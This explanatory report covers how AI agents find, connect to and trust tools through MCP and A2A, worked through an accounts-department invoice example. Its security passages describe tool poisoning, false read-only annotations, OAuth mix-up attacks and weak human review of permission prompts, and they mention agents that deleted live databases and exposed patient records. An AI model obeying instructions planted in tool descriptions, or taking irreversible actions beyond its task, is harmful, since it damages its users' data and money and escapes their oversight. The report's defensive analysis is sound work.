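# How AI agents find, connect to and trust tools: MCP, A2A and tool discovery

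## Why an agent must find tools while it works

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model's output can lead to actions as well as text. Each action is a call to a tool, a function outside the model, such as a database query or a payment, that the program runs when the model requests it. In most agents, a developer or administrator chooses the tools beforehand. Adding a tool became much easier in November 2024 with the release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application list and call the tools offered by a separate program, called a server. Another open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent read what another can do and give it a task. People have since published well over a hundred thousand tools, far more than any one agent's owner could examine.

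### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot run anything itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the program around the model runs tools for it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request and standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it returns a request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model returns a message with no further requests.

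A tool call is a request to run a tool, made up of the tool's name and some arguments. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Tool use with Claude*, the model produces the name "get_weather" and one argument, the location San Francisco. The developer's code looks up the weather and returns the result, and the model writes a sentence saying that it is 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. The model can form this call because the program has put a definition of the tool into the prompt. The definition contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts and sometimes what it returns. For example, Codex has a tool named "shell" that runs commands on the user's computer. Its schema lists the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit, and marks only the command as required.

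According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model receives the schema that a tool's developer supplied and the result of each call, but never the tool's code. The model therefore chooses between tools based on descriptions that other people wrote. If a tool is described as checking tax numbers but its code does something else, the model cannot tell from the definition alone.

Tool definitions also take up space in the model's context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can use for one call, counting both input and output. They share that space with the instructions, the conversation and the results of all earlier tool calls. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, and Codex has to replace the conversation with a shorter version whenever it grows past a set length. Describing every tool in the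 world to the model at the start therefore can't solve the problem of missing tools. Adding tools mid-conversation can require extra computation, because model providers normally reuse their work on the unchanged part of a prompt, and Bolin lists a change of tools among the things that prevent this.

The model itself has no permissions. The logins, keys and file access belong to the program that runs the tool, which usually gets them from the user. That program may be the developer's own code, the model provider's servers or an MCP server written by a third party. Which program runs the tool affects safety. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. But Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

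### One invoice

Suppose a company runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent has to match a foreign supplier's invoice to a purchase order, check the supplier's tax number and schedule the payment, but its only tool reads the company's ledger.

The loop handles the matching without trouble. The model produces a call to the ledger tool with the order number, and the program runs the call and returns the order, including a supplier's name and an amount that the model can compare with the invoice.

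The agent gets stuck when it has to check the supplier's tax number. The model can probably use its training to check that the number has the right format for the supplier's country, but not that the tax authority issued it to this supplier or that the registration is still valid. According to Anthropic's guidance, a model needs a tool for current or external data and for actions with side effects, but not for summaries, translations or general knowledge. The tax check requires external data, so the agent needs a tool. It can stop and ask a person to install one, look for one itself, or let the model guess. Guessing is the dangerous option because a reader could not tell the guess from a checked result.

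The payment has a side effect, and for this step the accounts agent needs a way to work with another agent. In this example, the bank provides its own agent, which may ask questions and may take hours to finish. The accounts agent has to hand over a task and follow its progress, which A2A is designed for.

### Finding, listing and selecting

People who write about agents use "discovery" for three different steps. Finding means learning that a tool exists. Listing means reading what a connected server offers. Selecting means picking one tool for the task. The accounts agent can list every tool on its ledger server, but none of them checks tax numbers, so it has to find a checker elsewhere. Once it has found four checkers, or connected to a server with forty tools, listing is easy and selecting becomes the hard part. A better search index helps with finding but does little for a model that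 picks badly from a list.

At present, people find most of the tools that agents use. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, a developer or an IT administrator has to find a tool, judge whether it is useful and trustworthy, connect it, and keep the connection up to date. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, comes with a small set of built-in tools, and a keen developer might work with dozens, but hundreds of thousands exist. Microsoft and its partners propose that the AI application search for tools itself. It would describe the task in plain language to a search service, which would return matching tools with details of what each one does, who provides it and how to reach it. The application would then call the tool it selects through that tool's own protocol.

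Microsoft has an interest in this specification, since its subsidiary GitHub launched a product based on it at the same time. The announcement contains no measurement of how well agents perform with it. Microsoft does acknowledge that the specification does not replace authentication, authorization or an organisation's own decisions about trust. Of the administrator's four jobs, a search service can take over finding tools, and MCP and A2A make connecting to them easier. Someone must still judge whether a tool deserves trust, and it is no longer obvious who that should be.

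### Why the stakes rise

A person who installs a tax-number checker can look up the publisher, ask a colleague, and test the tool on a number she knows is false. She chooses once and uses the same tool for every later invoice. An agent that finds a checker while it works chooses in seconds and may choose again for the next invoice. It relies mostly on the publisher's own description, which may be the only evidence it has.

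A person might still review the tools an agent chooses, but the available figures on human review come from a single company and concern coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands were presumably harmless. A more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for an automated check that it sells as part of the product, and testers in an artificial environment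 have less to lose than developers working on their own code. The experiment also did not test the choice of tools, which could well be harder to review because a tool's name need not reveal the kind of danger that is visible in the text of a command.

Other data from the same company point to more supervision. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they seem to have changed how they supervise rather than stopped. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though a Claude model classified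 each call separately, without information about the customers' wider systems. These figures suggest that approving single steps becomes a weak check when there are many of them, but that people have not given up oversight altogether. Users also rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans, against 3% of single permission requests, perhaps because they consider rarer and larger questions more carefully.

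The harm from choosing the wrong tool depends on what the tool can do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that agents in production have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and that they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. An agent with only tools for reading and analysis can mislead its user, but it cannot move money itself. A tool that runs with the user's permissions can do whatever those permissions allow, including actions the task doesn't require. A wrongly chosen tax-number checker might report an invalid number as valid, and if it also has access to the ledger, it could copy or change the ledger.

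### How errors add up

Long jobs involve many choices. Let p be the chance of a wrong choice at any one step, and suppose that the steps are independent of each other. The chance of getting all of n steps right is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one wrong choice is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an error rate (p) of 1% per step and 50 steps (n), the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. With ten steps, it would be 9.6%. With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, it would be 4.9%. The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement, but the calculation shows why an error rate that seems acceptable for one choice may be too high for a whole job.

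The same reasoning can be used to estimate, from a model's error rate, how long a job it can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the number of steps at which a model's chance of a flawless run falls to a given level s. It is roughly ln(s)/ln(a), where a is the chance of getting a single step right. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Raising accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer job. The paper assumes that accuracy is constant and independent across steps, and that the model never repairs a mistake.

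Their experiments show how the first assumption fails. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the models had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. To learn why, the researchers edited the models' records of their own earlier answers. Even when the record was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the task's length alone. Planting errors in the record lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of errors. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before they answer.

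If accuracy falls with length alone, p grows during the job and the 39.5% figure is too low. If errors lead to further errors, the chance of a first error stays the same, but more errors follow it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which an early mistake stays in an agent's working material, such as an intermediate table or a stored hypothesis, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. In the invoice job, the agent would write a false "valid" into the supplier's record and rely on it for every later payment.

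Assuming that the choices are independent can also make the figure too high. An agent may pick the same bad checker fifty times because the same description misled it each time. In the extreme case, one choice with a 1% risk of error settles all fifty, so the chance of any error is 1%, but if that choice is wrong, all fifty checks are worthless. The figure can also be too high because a failed call often returns an error message, which lets the agent try something else. Wrong choices matter most when they produce a plausible result, because the agent then gets no error message.

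Studies disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human, which is another form of the assumption behind the sum. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports this pattern. Across 10,664 runs with nine models, success fell roughly geometrically with the number of steps, and a model that did well at 8 steps could be close to failure at 32. Later fits to data on tasks of different lengths gave a risk that declines as the task goes on, and Ord dropped the constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such comparisons cannot show how risk changes within a task. If some tasks are harder, agents fail early on those, and the remaining runs seem to get safer even if the risk within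 each task is constant. Under either account, longer jobs fail more often. The actual failure rate for an accounts agent has to be measured by running the job many times.

### What 177,000 public tools show

The argument about permissions is stronger if agents actually use tools that change things. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has collected the most evidence on this. Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, and added the entries of Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred entries, and used a language model to discard everything that was not a working server with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

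The language model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their classifications on this distinction matched the model's 81% of the time. Stein measured usage by monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard package libraries for JavaScript and Python, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

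Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in these downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, so the shift comes much more from what people install than from what developers write. General-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer account for most of the increase. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads.

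Stein acknowledges that downloads are a weak proxy for use. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called it. Downloads also miss servers that run remotely and copies from a company's own store. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a server with thirty action tools and one popular search function adds thirty uses to the action count. Just 13 servers account for 79% of NPM downloads. A few successful browser-control packages could therefore explain much of the rise from 27% to 65%, and misclassifying a few servers could change its size. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The direction of the trend is believable, but the exact percentages deserve less weight.

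Payment tools are a small part of this growth. Stein counted 47 servers with payment functions in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That 34-fold rise seems to have kept pace with public tools of every kind, which rose 36-fold over the same months. Tools are also getting easier to produce. The share of new servers with traces of an AI coding agent in their first month went from 6% to 62%, and vetting a tool may take longer than the afternoon needed to publish it.

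### When a few fixed tools are enough

Many agents never need to find tools. Stein cites a survey of people who build and run agents in which 68% limited theirs, typically to no more than ten steps before a human steps in. Bolin lists Codex's own tools as a shell, a planning tool and a web search. An agent that keeps to such a list can also use tools its model was trained on. Anthropic publishes standard schemas for a few common operations, such as running commands and editing files, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with exactly those schemas. The models call these tools more reliably, and recover from errors better, than they do with a custom tool for the same purpose, so a newly found tool starts at a disadvantage.

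A fixed list of tools works best when the developer can foresee the tasks, the tasks recur often, and the systems involved belong to one organisation. Much software work is like this, and a shell meets many of its needs because it can run so many other programs. A fixed list also suits work where mistakes are serious and the other parties seldom change. In these cases there is little reason to find tools at run time, because doing so adds risk and saves only a one-time installation.

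An agent with a short list of tools can do more if the list includes a browser or a shell. The accounts agent, for example, could open the tax authority's website instead of using a dedicated checker. It would not have to search for a tool, but it would still have to establish that it had the right website. It would also have much more power than the job requires.

A fixed list of tools is no longer enough when the work keeps bringing in new counterparties and other people's systems. If the accounts department pays suppliers in five countries, a developer can install the right checkers in advance and the agent only has to choose among them. If a supplier from a sixth country appears twice a year, the agent can stop and ask, which causes a day's delay. But a marketplace that pays thousands of sellers, with new countries and new banks every week, would need somebody constantly installing tools,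 or would have to let its agents find some of them.

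## Connecting to a tool with the Model Context Protocol

Without a shared standard, every AI application needs its own connector to each service it uses, so M applications and N services need up to M × N connectors. With a standard, each application implements the calling side once and each service implements the answering side once, for a total of M + N implementations. Ten applications and fifty services would need 60 implementations instead of up to 500 connectors. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* describes this reduction as a main benefit of MCP. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which did something similar for programming languages and development tools.

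The saving depends on the number of applications and services. M × N exceeds M + N only if (M − 1)(N − 1) is greater than 1, so there is no saving with two applications and two services. A company with one agent and one ledger would do less work by connecting them directly, and MCP helps it mainly by letting it use servers other people have already written. The formula also leaves out permissions, which each user still has to grant to each service. Authorization takes up most of the time developers spend on integration, according to the maintainers' July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

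Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. In December 2025, according to OrchestKit's developer documentation, governance passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The specification of 28 July 2026 is the fifth release. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software libraries at over 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. That figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

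### Host, client and server

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application, here the program that runs the accounts agent. It creates one client for each server, which connects only to that server. A server is a program that offers tools, such as the one that gives access to the company's ledger. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which servers are connected, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers.

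The model can undo this separation because it reads results from all the servers and writes the arguments for every call. A supplier's bank details from the ledger could end up in a call to a tax checker. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid accidental or malicious leaks.

A server can be local or remote. A local server runs as a process on the user's machine, and the client exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (the "stdio" transport). A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client sends it HTTP requests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP was originally designed for a single application, such as Claude Desktop, and a local server. Local and remote servers carry different risks. A local server is someone else's code running on the user's computer, often with the user's own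 access to files. A remote server has no such access, but it receives whatever the client sends, and its operator can replace the code at any time without the user installing anything.

### The ledger lookup, step by step

Suppose the accounts agent has to find purchase order PO-4471 on a remote ledger server. The client may begin with a "server/discover" request. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to support this request but lets clients skip it. The reply lists the protocol versions the server supports, the kinds of features it offers and, optionally, plain-language instructions for the model.

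The client then sends "tools/list", and the server returns a definition of each tool, in several pages if the list is long. Besides the name, description and schema, a definition can include annotations about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. The host places the definitions in the model's prompt.

The client must already have the server's address to send either request, so neither one finds unknown servers, despite the name "server/discover". Other systems, such as the MCP Registry and server cards, supply the address.

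The protocol also leaves the choice of tool to the model. In this case, the model asks for the tool "get_purchase_order" with the order number as its argument. The client turns the model's output into this request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_purchase_order",
    "arguments": { "order_number": "PO-4471" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
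      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "accounts-agent", "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| jsonrpc | The version of JSON-RPC, the general message format that MCP uses |
| id | A label that the server repeats in its response, so that the client can match the two |
| method | The operation, here a tool call |
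| params | The content of the request |
| name | The tool's name, as it appears in the server's list |
| arguments | The values that the model supplied, which have to fit the tool's schema |
| _meta | Information about the client and the protocol, separate from the task |
| protocolVersion | The release of MCP that the client is using (required) |
| clientCapabilities | Optional features that the client supports, such as putting a server's question to the user; empty here (required) |
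| clientInfo | The application's name and version, as the application itself reports them (recommended) |

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject any request that lacks either of the two mandatory fields in "_meta". The short sample requests in the announcements of the release candidate and the final version omit both fields, probably to save space. A developer who copies one will get an error from any server that follows the specification.

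Over HTTP, the client must also copy the method and the tool's name into the request's headers. A company's gateway can then allow or block specific tools without reading the body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate. Otherwise, a caller could get past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body.

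The ledger server looks up the order and returns a result with the same id as the request. The result contains text for the model and may also contain structured data, such as a supplier's name and an amount in separate fields. If the tool has a schema for its results, the server must follow it, and the client should check that it did. The host adds the result to the prompt, and the agent loop continues.

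MCP separates two kinds of failure. If the client asks for a tool that does not exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can rarely fix. If the order number has the wrong format or the ledger is unavailable, the server returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation. The client should pass this explanation to the model so it can correct the call and try again. Neither mechanism catches a plausible wrong answer, such as an amount of 1,840 euros that fits the schema but does not match the ledger.

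The specification recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), contained the same sentence. In such specifications, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement. The Model Context Protocol overview is stricter and requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it acknowledges that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The ledger request above doesn't show whether a person approved it. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that even asking for approval may provide only limited protection.

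### Resources and prompts

Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompts. Resources are data that an application can read, such as files, database records or policy documents, and each has its own address. In MCP, "prompt" has the narrower meaning of a message template for users. The ledger server might have a "month-end reconciliation" prompt that a clerk picks from a menu. The model decides when to call a tool, and the user decides when to use a prompt. Both the model and the user can use resources, and the host can also load them without a request from the model.

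Suppose the company has a rule that invoices above 10,000 euros need a second approval. If the ledger server publishes its payment rules as a resource, the client can find the resource with "resources/list" and fetch the text with "resources/read", and the host can put the text into the model's prompt at the start of every job. If the rules were available only through a tool, they would reach the model only if it called that tool. A tool works better for searching purchase orders, because the company may have a million of them and the host cannot determine in advance which one a job will require.

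A tool can return a link to a resource instead of its full content. For example, the ledger might return the order's main details with a link to a scanned copy, which the host fetches only if the model needs it. A server can label a resource with its intended audience, its importance and the date of its last change, which helps the host decide what to include in the prompt. The client can also ask to be notified when a resource changes. Once the host adds a resource to the prompt, the model reads it as text alongside everything else, so a resource from an unknown publisher calls for the same caution as a tool description.

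### What changed in July 2026

Before the 2026 release, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool. It sent an "initialize" request with its protocol version and capabilities, and a remote server could answer with a session ID that the client attached to every later request. Session IDs were awkward for large services, which run many identical copies of a server and use a load balancer to spread requests among them. A request with a session ID had to go to the copy that issued the ID, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions.

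The new release removes the opening exchange and the session. Every request now contains the version and capabilities that the client used to send once, so any copy of the server can answer it. Repeating this information adds little overhead compared with maintaining a shared store.

**Handles.** Some jobs still need the server to keep information between calls. For a payment run of twenty invoices, the ledger server can offer a tool that opens a batch and returns an identifier, or handle, such as "batch_a1b2". The model then passes this handle as an ordinary argument each time it adds an invoice. The Model Context Protocol release candidate announcement says this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another, but it gives no measurements. The model has to copy the handle correctly, and the handle can get lost when a program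 such as Codex shortens a long conversation.

Handles also give tool developers more responsibility for security. A server that can identify its callers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the batch. A server without logins cannot do that, and anyone who learns the handle can use it, so the handle should be hard to guess and should expire. The Agentic AI Foundation warns in a post that a handle with unlimited power just moves the risk from one layer to another. Akamai, a security vendor, says the release eliminates protocol session hijacking but expects attackers to look for weaknesses in the state that applications now manage themselves.

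**Lost connections.** If the connection breaks before a response arrives, the client can no longer resume it. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client must send the request again with a new id. Repeating a ledger lookup is harmless, but repeating a payment call could pay the supplier twice if the server had already made the payment when the connection broke. The server couldn't identify the repeat from the new id, so a payment tool needs another way to recognise duplicates, such as a payment reference among its arguments.

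**Cached lists.** A tool list now comes with two hints about how a client may reuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines "ttlMs" as the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh after receiving it, so a value of 300,000 gives it five minutes. The other hint, "cacheScope", determines whether different users may share the stored copy. Caching saves the client from fetching the same list repeatedly. Servers should also keep the tools in the same order, so that an unchanged list does not cause extra computation. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that the official Python library defaults to a lifetime of zero and no sharing between users, so nothing changes for a server whose developer ignores these settings.

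The lifetime is only a hint. If the ledger's operator changes a tool after one minute, the client could work from the old description for another four. A server can offer change notifications, which make the stored list stale at once, but only subscribed clients receive them. A server may also show different tools to callers with different permissions. If the sharing setting for such a list is wrongly "public", a shared gateway could show one user's tools to another.

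**Questions from the server.** A server sometimes needs more information partway through a call. Suppose the ledger has two orders numbered PO-4471, from different years. The server returns a result of the type "input_required", with a question and, if it needs one, a block of text recording its progress. The host asks the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer, the block of text and a new id. Any copy of the server can finish the job, because the repeated call contains everything it needs. Earlier releases relied on a connection that stayed open for the server's question. The new rules also let a server ask questions only while it is processing a client's request.

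The May announcement of the release candidate spelled this result type "inputRequired". Clients must treat unrecognised result types as invalid, so a server that uses the May spelling will fail with clients that follow the final text.

The release also deprecates three features. They will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt them. Roots lets a client tell a server which folders to work in. Developers can now pass a folder as an argument or set it in the server's configuration instead. Sampling lets a server ask the host's model to generate text, but a server that needs a model should now call a model provider directly. Other standard tools can handle the diagnostic messages that Logging sends from a server to the client. For long calls, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server return a task handle that the client uses to check progress.

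Many servers will take time to update. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that 89.4% of the services observed in a scan on 28 April 2026 used the March 2025 version, although two newer versions had been released by then. The client and server negotiated a version at the start of a session, so this share may partly reflect which version the scanner proposed. Still, hosts that work with existing servers will need to support both the old and new methods for some time. The Agentic AI Foundation says the update should be modest for most servers that only look things up and larger for those that depend on sessions or long-running work.

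### Authorization

MCP uses OAuth to let a user give an application limited access to a remote server. OAuth is the standard behind the web pages that ask whether an app may see someone's calendar or files. When the accounts agent first contacts the ledger server without permission, the server refuses the request and returns the address of a document that identifies the authorization server handling its logins. The client reads the document and opens the authorization server's page in a browser, where the user approves the access. The authorization server then sends back a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client attaches this token to every later request.

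The token represents permissions, or scopes, granted by a particular user. If it has only a scope for reading orders, the ledger server can return that user's purchase orders but should refuse to change them. If the agent tries to make a change, the server can identify the missing scope in its reply, and the client can ask the user to grant it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that clients request only the scopes they need.

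A token is also valid for only one MCP server. The client has to name the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other services. If the ledger server needs data from another company's system, it must get a separate token for that system and may not pass on the one it received from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that these rules prevent one service's token from being misused at another.

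Scopes do not limit what the server can do with its own access. The ledger server may have full control of the accounting database, and a user who grants only read permission relies on the server to respect that limit.

The 2026 changes mostly address the confusion that can arise when one client uses many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, someone who controls one of these servers tricks the client into sending it a code that an honest authorization server issued. The attacker may then be able to use the code to get into the user's account. Clients must now record which authorization server they expect an answer from and compare it with the issuer's name (the "iss" value) in the response before they send the code anywhere. They must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and never reuse them with another.

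The protection is incomplete because authorization servers do not yet have to send their names. When a response arrives without a name, the client must reject it if the server has announced that it sends one, and otherwise goes ahead without the check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later release.

The final text also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application registers separately with each authorization server. The preferred method is for the application to publish one description of itself at a web address, where every authorization server can read it.

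All these rules matter only if a server uses authorization, and MCP makes it optional. Local servers do not use this procedure at all and instead take their credentials from the environment in which they run. For remote servers, the best independent count is in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). The researchers found 7,973 live remote servers:

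| Access to the server | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| Neither | 3,233 | 40.55% |

About six in ten servers required some kind of credential, and three in ten used OAuth. The count covers only servers that the researchers could find and reach, so it is little guide to those inside company networks. A server that provides public information, such as weather forecasts, doesn't need a login. But the researchers examined a random selection of the servers that required no credential and found that they can expose sensitive data.

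Censys, an internet-scanning company, found more services, 12,520 at 8,758 addresses. Of these, 687 offered control over a system, including the ability to run commands, but the count does not show how many of them a stranger could use. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes one way an open server can do serious damage, which is by accepting requests from anyone and carrying them out with credentials stored on the server. Wiz sells security products and has a reason to stress such cases, but the mechanism is clear. If the accounts department put its ledger server online in this way, anyone who found the address could read the ledger.

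### What a valid connection does not establish

Authorization protects a server and its data from unknown callers. It does not establish whether the accounts agent can trust an unfamiliar tax-number checker. The checker's server may follow the protocol, complete the OAuth procedure and return results that fit the schema, and still be useless or hostile.

A tool's description and annotations may be false, and no part of the protocol compares them with the code. A post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes hosts that might skip confirmation for a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, and ask for it if the server marks the tool as destructive. A dishonest publisher can mark a destructive tool as read-only. The specification requires clients to consider annotations "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers", but it doesn't define how a host should establish that a server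 is trusted. A description can also contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as tool poisoning.

A tool's name does not identify it either. Names should be unique within one server, but the ledger server and the tax checker may each offer a tool called "search". If the host puts both into the prompt under that name, it cannot tell which one the model is calling. The specification recommends adding a prefix that identifies the server, but warns against relying on the name the server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same name. The host should therefore assign the prefix itself.

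The connection also doesn't show who the operator is or whether they are honest. The server's reported name and version are "not verified by the protocol", and the specification advises against using them for security decisions. Completing the OAuth procedure adds little assurance, because the MCP server specifies which authorization server to use, and a dishonest operator can run both. With an encrypted web connection, the client can confirm that it has reached the domain in the address, but it needs another source to establish who owns that domain. A server could call itself "National Tax Authority" and return "valid" for every number it receives, while sending only messages that comply with MCP.

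## Handing work to another agent with A2A

The accounts agent can read purchase orders through MCP, but it still has to get the supplier paid. Suppose the invoice is for 8,000 Swiss francs, and the company keeps its money in euros and has never paid this supplier before. The bank has to screen the new payee, convert the money and get approval from someone at the company, and it may ask for a missing document. Because the steps depend on the payment, the accounts agent uses A2A to hand the whole job to the bank's agent.

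### When a tool call is not enough

An agent calling a tool chooses the action and its arguments, whereas an agent delegating work describes the result it wants and lets the other agent work out the steps. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes tools as having structured inputs and outputs, behaving predictably and often finishing in one exchange. It describes agents as planning, using several tools, keeping track of longer work and holding conversations. The project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents.

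That advice is hard to apply to programs that fall in between. Long calls and follow-up questions don't necessarily require A2A, because MCP can now handle both. A more practical test is whether the caller could write down every argument in advance, along with a rule for recognising a correct result. If so, a tool call is simpler and easier to check. The tax check passes this test even if the authority takes an hour to reply, because the caller sends a number and gets back "valid" or "invalid". A payment in euros to a supplier the bank already knows also passes. The Swiss payment doesn't pass, because the bank's questions depend on what it finds along the way.

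Microsoft's *Agent to Agent* recommends A2A when agents run as separate services, or when another team owns an agent and the caller has no access to its code, model or deployment. The blog post *A2A vs MCP* points out that if all the agents are parts of one program, the developer can call them as functions. The accounts department wouldn't need A2A to connect two of its own agents in the same codebase.

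### Origins and adoption

Google launched A2A in April 2025. In June it gave the specification, software libraries and developer tools to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding members. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also governs MCP.

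Version 1.0 broke existing software. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details, such as the names of operations and task states. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification, so developers should check which version each library supports.

The published adoption figures count organisations that support A2A, not how many run A2A agents or how many tasks those agents handle. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 50 supporting organisations in April 2025 and more than 150 a year later. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), also from April 2026, gives "over 100 technology companies", the same number Surapaneni and colleagues reported in June 2025. The blog post *MCP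 vs A2A in 2026* dates the figure of 150 to July 2025. If that date is right, the published count has barely changed since then.

There is some evidence that A2A is in use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists deployments such as Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, which can hand long tasks to agents inside apps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also built A2A into their cloud platforms. But the foundation promotes the protocol and gives no usage figures for any of them.

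### The bank's Agent Card

An Agent Card is a JSON document that describes an agent, including what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The accounts agent's program requests the card from a fixed path on the bank's web domain, "/.well-known/agent-card.json". The company already knows the domain because it is the bank's customer. For an unfamiliar agent, the program would first have to find an address elsewhere, such as in a catalogue.

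A shortened card for the bank's agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Bank Payments Agent",
  "description": "Arranges supplier payments for business customers.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.bank.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
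  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerToken": {
      "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" }
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "supplier-payment",
      "name": "Supplier payment",
      "description": "Pays a supplier at home or abroad and reports the result.",
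      "tags": ["payments", "foreign exchange"],
      "examples": ["Pay this invoice in Swiss francs by Friday."]
    }
  ]
}
```

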